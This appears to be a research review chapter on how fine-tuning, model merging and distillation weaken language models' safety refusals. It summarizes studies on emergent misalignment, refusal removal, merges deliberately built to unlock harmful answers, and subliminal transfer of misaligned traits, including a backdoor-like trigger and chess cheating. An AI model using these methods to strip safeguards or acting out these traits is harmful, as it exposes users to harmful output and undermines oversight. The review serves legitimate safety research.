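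A model may still recognize a harmful request after fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training mainly teaches a model to connect what it already knows about harmful content to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection without erasing the knowledge. The researchers copied the last layer's activity from a model with intact safeguards into its fine-tuned copy, at the point where a reply begins, and this restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word.

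Better evidence is that a small change can restore refusals. Guo and colleagues started every reply with an apology. Although the apology contained no information about which requests were harmful, the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another.

### Evidence from older and newer models

Qi and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of general-purpose instructions with answers. They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection about images. They sent the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the percentage that received a 5.

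| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Fine-tuning weakened safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than other safeguards, so a short test on other topics could have missed much of the change. A higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per adjustment) generally weakened safeguards further.

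Both models are old, but researchers keep finding the same effect in newer ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety even after training on school mathematics, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in models that take audio input, where training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 per cent.

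Some developers now treat this as an established risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the unintended loss of safeguards among the accident risks of open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.

### Fine-tuned models that people have published

In most of these experiments, researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had made and published on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 derivatives of four small base models (1 to 2 billion parameters), tagged as fine-tuned versions or adapters (small files of changes that a user adds to the original). A keyword filter left 1,298, and an AI judge then checked whether each model's documentation covered its task, training method, data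 and safety. Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models and tested derivatives of only two of the four base models.

The final panel has 14 models. Two are the official instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which serve as references for the other twelve. The table shows how many points each of the twelve gained or lost against its reference, on scales from 0 to 100. A negative number is always a worse result. In the column for harmless requests, it means the model refused more of them.

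| Model | Purpose | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base model, before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
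| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | Coding | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Coding | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
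| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

General ability fell in all twelve models, but safety fell in only some. On harmful requests, the eight Llama models lost 4.9 points on average, while the four Qwen models gained 0.7. The Qwen gain comes entirely from Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which also refused far more harmless requests, so it had become more likely to refuse requests in general and may not have become better at recognizing harmful ones.

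The Llama average probably overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because it includes the base model, which never had the safeguards. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct may not have had them either. Han and Takahashi compared the parameters in one layer of each model with those of the official instruction-trained model. The base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct each differed by 18.3 per cent, while the other five differed by at most 3.8 per cent. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct most likely started from the base model. Without these three models, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 0.9.

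If that is right, Aegis-SFT-DPO is slightly safer than the model it came from but much less safe than the official version. A user who wants to rely on tests of the original model therefore has to know which version of Llama a derivative came from.

The measurements are also rough. Abliterated was deliberately altered to remove its refusals, yet it lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal largely failed or these tests barely register it. The official Llama model scored only 55.8 out of 100 on harmful requests. Three AI judges labeled the answers, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of them.

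The panel also cannot show how common safety loss is on Hugging Face, because Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models, chose them for variety and deliberately included unsafe ones. They say their averages are not population rates. They also tested four derivatives each of two larger models, with similarly mixed results. The derivatives' average score on harmful requests was 1.4 points above the original's for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3 points below it for Qwen3.5-27B.

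### What separates the cases

The training method makes a large difference to safety. Guo and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca examples, once by adjusting all the parameters and once with LoRA, which adjusts far fewer. They used the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark but a different AI judge. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
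|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all parameters | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

Adjusting all the parameters removed most refusals after 100 examples, but it also badly damaged the model's other abilities. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25 per cent, so it seems very unlikely that anyone would release that model.

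The LoRA results are more realistic and in one respect more worrying, because a developer who checked only general knowledge might well have approved a model that had become much less safe. With 5,000 examples, Llama lost only about 3 points on MMLU, while its share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent. Qwen barely changed under the same fine-tuning, so the choice of base model also matters.

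Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave only limited protection. Guo and colleagues first trained a copy of Llama on about 10,000 examples of refusals, after which it gave no unsafe answers. After they fine-tuned all its parameters on 100 harmless examples, 59.6 per cent of its answers were unsafe.

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends more on the answers in the training data than on the questions. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then trained it on those. The model lost much less safety than it did with the original answers, and with Dolly it was at first safer than before fine-tuning. Since the questions and the procedure were the same, most of the loss must come from answers that differ from what the model would have written itself.

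*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific cause of weakened safeguards: training that pushes a model from refusing to answering. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and training a model to answer them may teach it to refuse less in general. In the paper's experiments, data that required this change weakened safeguards substantially, while ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. A hospital would be training for this kind of change if it fine-tuned a model to stop refusing innocent questions about overdoses.

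Even within one field, fine-tuned models can be more or less safe than their general-purpose counterparts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven had a lower rate of safety violations, and there was no significant difference overall. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect, but a hospital can infer little about a model's safety just from knowing that it is a medical fine-tune.

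In *FinGuard* (2026), training a model to detect breaches of financial rules slightly improved its detection of unsafe content in general, from 79.2 to 81.0 on a standard accuracy score for user requests. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that a model's ability to recognize harmful requests can survive fine-tuning, but a model that recognizes them does not necessarily refuse them.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

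A refusal test can miss another kind of change, called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Even a remark like "I am bored" could prompt one. Researchers have since produced the effect with other narrow data, including risky financial advice and bad car maintenance advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and even very small adapters can cause it.

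Most of these datasets are deliberately bad, but a company could collect something similar by accident. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also did, to a lesser degree.

It is hard to measure how often a model misbehaves after such training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the rate changes substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers. Rates for different models are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge scored all the answers. The usual measure also does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

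The misbehavior depends on the context in which the data is presented as well as its content. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write the training answers and adopts that character in other contexts.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for this. It identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad data all affected. Blocking these directions during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Applying the same restriction to the parameter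 updates instead of the activity left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent.

Other findings suggest that different kinds of bad data work through shared parts of the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their role in the misbehavior. Three of the top five positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes such explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning makes a model partly forget its safety training and revert to earlier patterns. These explanations could all be partly right, and researchers have not settled why such narrow data have such broad effects.

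### Repairing the loss

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data can partly offset the loss of safety from fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, still far above the original model's 5.5 per cent. Adding 1,000 examples gave no further benefit, with a rate of 22.1 per cent.

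Guo and colleagues had much better results by training models on refusals after fine-tuning. Ten refusal examples reduced unsafe answers to zero in models they had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. The repaired models mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge and reading. But a model that refuses everything would also give no unsafe answers, and those tests might not reveal this.

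Developers can also restrict the training itself. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, a method that compares the original model with the version from before safety training to find the changes that made it safe. If a LoRA update departs too far from those changes, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the update that aligns with them. The method needs no extra data but requires the parameters of both versions.

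Someone who downloads a finished model may not have the training data or the budget to retrain it. Han and Takahashi designed a patch for this situation. They estimate a direction v in the original model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and then add to each selected block of parameters W the change

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

where v has length 1 and λ sets the strength. This multiplies the part of the block's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.2, the strength they mainly used for the small models, that part grows by a fifth. The calculation takes a minute or two, and the same patch fits every derivative of the original.

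The patch raised the eight Llama models' average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, putting it above the official model's score. It left general ability unchanged on average but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 2.1 points. The average over all four measures fell for three of the eight models, including Vikhr-Instruct, which had the best score on harmful requests before the patch. Reversing the patch could weaken refusals, so Han and Takahashi want to control its release.

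*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a similar repair that copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model. Merging the fine-tuned model with another model is another option.

Emergent misalignment may be harder to undo than lost refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, editing the parameters after training did not remove the misbehavior. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which further training on harmless data lowered the misalignment score of a model's answer from 95 to 55 out of 100.

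### Predicting the loss before training

Testing the original model could replace testing its fine-tuned versions only if someone could use the training data or the original model to predict what fine-tuning would change.

Developers can partly predict from the training data whether fine-tuning will make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites earlier work that selected 100 harmless examples because they would change a model's parameters in much the same direction as harmful ones. After training on them, the model complied with over 70 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 13 per cent after training on 100 random examples. Ordinary toxicity filters often miss such examples because nothing in them looks harmful. *DataShield* (2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) propose other ways to score each example's risk, so that developers can leave out the riskiest.

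Leaving out the riskiest examples may not be enough. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to pick the 100 examples expected to do the least harm. After fine-tuning on them, Llama still gave unsafe answers 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for a random 100. With a second ranking method, the copy with the most safety training gave more unsafe answers after fine-tuning on the supposedly safer examples (70.6 per cent) than on random ones (63.4 per cent).

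The two results for random examples also differ widely, at 13 and 76 per cent, although both sets contained 100 harmless examples. A ranking can help a developer choose between examples, but it does not predict how unsafe the finished model will be.

Attempts to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour from the original model have had limited success. Zhang and colleagues recorded the original's internal activity as it read each test question, and used it to predict how badly a fine-tuned version would answer. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation between questions, but fitting them required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. The method can therefore help to identify which remaining questions a partly tested model will answer badly, but it does not show whether a new fine-tuned model will be safe.

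Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't reliably show how much safety it has lost, either. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had turned each model's refusal direction away from the original's. Across the twelve small models, this was only weakly related to the overall loss in safety and ability (a rank correlation of −0.23). Sushi-Coder had the largest overall loss of the Qwen models, even though its refusal direction had hardly moved.

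Chance limits how accurately a developer can forecast a fine-tuned model's safety. Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the resulting models fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of harmful requests. Part of that range comes from randomness in the answers, and a developer can reduce its effect by repeating the test. The rest comes from the training run, so a developer has to test the copy it plans to release.

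## Merged and distilled models

A merged model has two or more parents. A distilled model usually has two, the teacher whose answers it learned from and the model whose parameters it started with. The parents may come from different developers who ran different tests. A quantized or fine-tuned model has only one original, so a tester at least knows whose safety results to look up.

### Merging arithmetic

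The simplest merge is a weighted average of two whole models. Other methods combine only the changes that fine-tuning made. Researchers call such a change a task vector, and compute it by subtracting the original's parameters from the fine-tuned model's:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

A person who wants to combine two skills can then add both task vectors to the original, each with its own weight:

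θ(merged) = θ(original) + λ₁ · τ₁ + λ₂ · τ₂

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and two people fine-tune it separately.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model A, fine-tuned for math | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Model B, fine-tuned for medicine | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Task vector of A | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | −0.12 |
| Even average of A and B | 0.51 | 0.155 |
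| Original plus both task vectors | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The even average equals the original plus half of each task vector. The second parameter falls with either method, even though the math training raised it, because B's change was four times as large as A's.

Some methods make this effect stronger. TIES discards the smallest changes, and where two models changed a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. In this example, it would set the second parameter to 0.08 and lose A's change completely. DARE deletes a random share of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate.

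People can also subtract a task vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the changes made by safety training can produce a model without safeguards.

### Unsafe and safe components

Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a badly aligned model with well-aligned ones can make the result unsafe. To prevent this, they generated safety data and used it to choose the merging weights.

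In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more systematically. They made 120 merged models from three chat models, two components, four merging methods and five weights. One component was a model fine-tuned for math, and the other was an "uncensored" model with its refusals removed. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two AI judges agreed it was.

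Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 17 per cent. These rates rose to 61 and 54 per cent as the weight of the uncensored component grew. The apparent safety gain in both models from the math component was largely a scoring error, mostly on requests for copyrighted text. The merging method hardly mattered.

Mistral 7B had weaker safeguards to begin with and answered 48 per cent of the requests. Adding either component raised this to between 51 and 65 per cent, and the math component raised it about as much as the uncensored one. A harmless component may therefore be safe to add only if the original model has strong safeguards, though this rests on one model with weak safeguards. Ma and colleagues also found that merged models with equally good results on these fixed requests could differ widely in how well they resisted deliberate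 attacks, often because the original models already differed.

Merging can also repair a model. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on doctor-patient conversations, then merged it with the safety-trained original. The last two columns show the percentage of harmful requests each version answered on two benchmarks. SLERP averages along an arc instead of a straight line.

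| Version | Medical score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.57 | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Merged by weighted average | 0.57 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Merged by SLERP | 0.58 | 5.8 | 24.3 |
| Merged by DARE | 0.58 | 5.6 | 23.4 |

A weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models removed most of the harmful answers and kept all of the gain in the medical score. The score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, so it doesn't show whether the advice was sound. The best balance came when the fine-tuned model contributed 50 to 60 per cent. An even merge answered 4 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests. It would have answered about 20 per cent if harmful answers changed in proportion to the fine-tuned model's share, so refusals seem to recover well before the parameters return to their original values.

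Models fine-tuned for reasoning, coding and calling software functions also improved, but fine-tuning had reduced their safety less. On Gemma 2B, the smallest model, a weighted average reduced harmful answers on AdvBench only from 4.75 to 4.55 per cent. Farn and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) reports a similar benefit for models specialized in technical fields.

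Hammoud's and Farn's results are compatible, because a merged model tends to become more like whatever someone adds to it. The meaning of "base model" in a recipe therefore matters a great deal. Farn and colleagues use the term for a model that has already had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* uses it for the version from before that training, and merging with that version weakened the safeguards.

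*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* plays down that loss, arguing that a merge of the two versions is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The experiment's scores roughly fit this claim, but the arithmetic of merging does not guarantee it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that someone can deliberately build a model that refuses harmful requests on its own but makes a merged model answer them.

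### Merging compared with drug interactions

A merged model can also lose a skill that one of its components had. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B for different safety tasks, then merged them with equal weights. One copy had learned to rate the harmfulness of medical requests from 0 to 3, and the other had learned to refuse jailbreak prompts.

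| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged by weighted average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusals but almost none of the ratings. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal training had used about 29 times as much data, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer, so they dominated the merged models, as the larger change did in the two-parameter example.

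Size is probably not the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, three of the four merging methods still gave correct ratings at most 10.5 per cent of the time. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, reached 20 per cent but refused only 29.2 per cent of jailbreaks.

The results may also exaggerate what the models lost. Random guessing among four ratings would be right 25 per cent of the time. A score below 1 per cent suggests the model had mostly stopped giving ratings, and it might still have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

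In a drug interaction, two products that companies tested separately cause harm when a patient takes both. Merging models poses a similar problem, though nobody seems to have published the comparison. Tests of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin alone, for example, would not have revealed the danger of taking it with gemfibrozil. Similarly, a tester could not have predicted the merged models' results knowing only that one Gemma model rated harm correctly 77 per cent of the time and that the other refused 88 per cent of jailbreaks.

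Testing every combination is impractical in both fields. A thousand fine-tuned versions of one model make 499,500 possible pairs, not counting the different merging methods and weights. Drug researchers can narrow the search by testing each drug separately to find which enzymes it blocks and which enzymes remove it.

Measurements of a task vector might serve the same purpose. A task vector's size partly predicts whether it will overwrite another. Ma and colleagues also measured how far a task vector overlaps with the parameter changes that remove refusals, and this overlap distinguished uncensored components from ordinary skills before merging. The method worked for uncensored models made with one technique, but it would not catch every component that is harmless on its own and weakens a merged model.

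The comparison is less useful once something has gone wrong. A merged model has a single set of parameters, so its user usually cannot remove one component the way a patient can stop taking one of two drugs.

### What a student learns from its teacher

A distilled model learns from text that the teacher wrote or, if the trainer has access to them, from the probabilities that the teacher gave each possible next word. Probabilities carry more information, because they include the words the teacher nearly chose. Trainers often combine them with ordinary reference answers:

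loss = (1 − α) · (error on the reference answers) + α · (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The student does not receive the teacher's parameters, filters or refusal training. If the training questions include no harmful requests, distillation can also weaken the refusals the student already had, as fine-tuning on harmless data can.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this with safety-trained teachers and students. They used the harmless Dolly instructions and set α to 0.5. For each student, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the benchmark where distillation did the most damage.

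| Student | Benchmark | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

A safety-trained teacher gave the students almost no protection. For Llama, distillation was considerably worse than fine-tuning on the same data.

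These students trained on text in the usual chat format, with special markers around each message. Without the markers, they lost less safety but also gained less skill. The results suggest that the combination of teacher and student formats matters most, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Llama's failure rate on HarmBench rose sharply, to 39.8 per cent when both teacher and student used the markers and to 29.8 per cent when neither did. When only one of them used the markers, it stayed close to the original level, at 11.4 or 13.4 per cent. Gemma's large loss also appeared only when both used them. Perhaps a student learns less of anything, good or bad, when its teacher reads the text in a different format.

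### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek trained six existing Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples from R1.

According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 went through a later stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, and there is no record of separate safety training for them. They could learn R1's refusals only from whatever examples the 800,000 samples contained.

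In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecom company China Unicom compared all six students with instruction-trained Llama and Qwen models of the same sizes. They used a Chinese-language benchmark. One part has multiple-choice questions about risky content, and the other has risky questions that a model should refuse. The table shows the percentage of correct choices and the percentage of harmful answers.

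| Student | Correct choices: comparison model | Correct choices: student | Harmful answers: comparison model | Harmful answers: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that four of the six student models became worse at recognizing risky content. All six became worse at recognizing discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than the comparison model, which is a measure closer to actual misuse.

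The comparison models may not be the ones DeepSeek started from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists plain Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the starting points of the 7B and 8B students, not the instruction-trained versions. If that is correct, the 7B student cannot have lost safeguards that only the instruction-trained version had.

Tests in English were less favorable to the 70B student. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the student with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper identifies as the student's starting point. The figures are the percentage of safe responses to harmful tasks.

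| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Helping with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Running unsafe code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on every task. R1's results would not have predicted the student's scores either, because the student was safer than R1 on cyberattacks and less safe on the first and third tasks. In the Chinese test, the same student had given half as many harmful answers as Llama, so the language and the choice of questions can reverse which model appears safer.

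When both models gave an unsafe answer to the same request, the student's was also more useful to the person asking. Its average score for social engineering skill in the phishing test was 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama and 2.89 for R1. Llama 3.3 graded the test, so small differences may not mean much. Distillation had therefore made misuse easier by increasing both the student's capability and its compliance with unsafe requests.

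Choosing a stronger teacher does not ensure a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students for safety on reasoning from several teachers. The amount of safety that carried over was not proportional to the teacher's size or capability.

Safety training after distillation seems more dependable. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and the six models distilled from it on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. On the Chinese benchmark, refusals of risky questions rose by 18.4 percentage points and harmful answers fell by 1.5 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

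### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their simplest experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

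Misaligned behavior passed to students in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers filtered 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, out of the training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers.

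A more realistic version of the experiment used the teacher's written reasoning on school math problems. Cloud and colleagues discarded every wrong answer and anything an AI judge flagged as suspicious, which removed 56 per cent of the material. The student trained on the rest still had a misalignment rate of about 8 per cent, even though a developer inspecting that data would have found correct solutions to math problems.

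The effect depends on the student's starting parameters. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, or between those two versions, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two open-weight models, OLMo and Qwen. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers, Qwen chose the tiger 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent.

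Some simple algebra shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ(T). On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J · Δ(T), where J records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by Δ(S) = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ(T), where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

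Δ(S) · Δ(T) = η · |J · Δ(T)|²

which is never negative. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different parameters, J · Δ(T) no longer describes the gap between the two models, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their proof covers a single small step and does not show how strong a trait will become after full training.

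Later experiments passed on more complicated traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used students that started from the same model as the teacher:

| Trait | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 27.3% | 59.8% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100% | 10.9% | 58.3% |
| Answering in French only if the prompt contains a woman's name | Trained to do this | Not reported | 23.5% with women's names, 0% with men's |

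The training data for the last two traits consisted only of numbers. The French example resembles a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, and an ordinary test would easily miss it. The researchers also taught a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, a skill the student could not have had before. The student learned part of this skill, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text alone taught it only the format of the answers. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

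There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction chose the wolf up to 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with the same instruction, but at most 19.9 per cent with a different one.

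Dubiński and colleagues' experiments all used LoRA at some stage, so they do not resolve this objection. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders do not know whether the original GPT experiments also depended on LoRA. The algebra applies to any training method, but the overlap could still be too small to matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that in one small model, the amount of transfer varied widely with the settings used to fine-tune the teacher.

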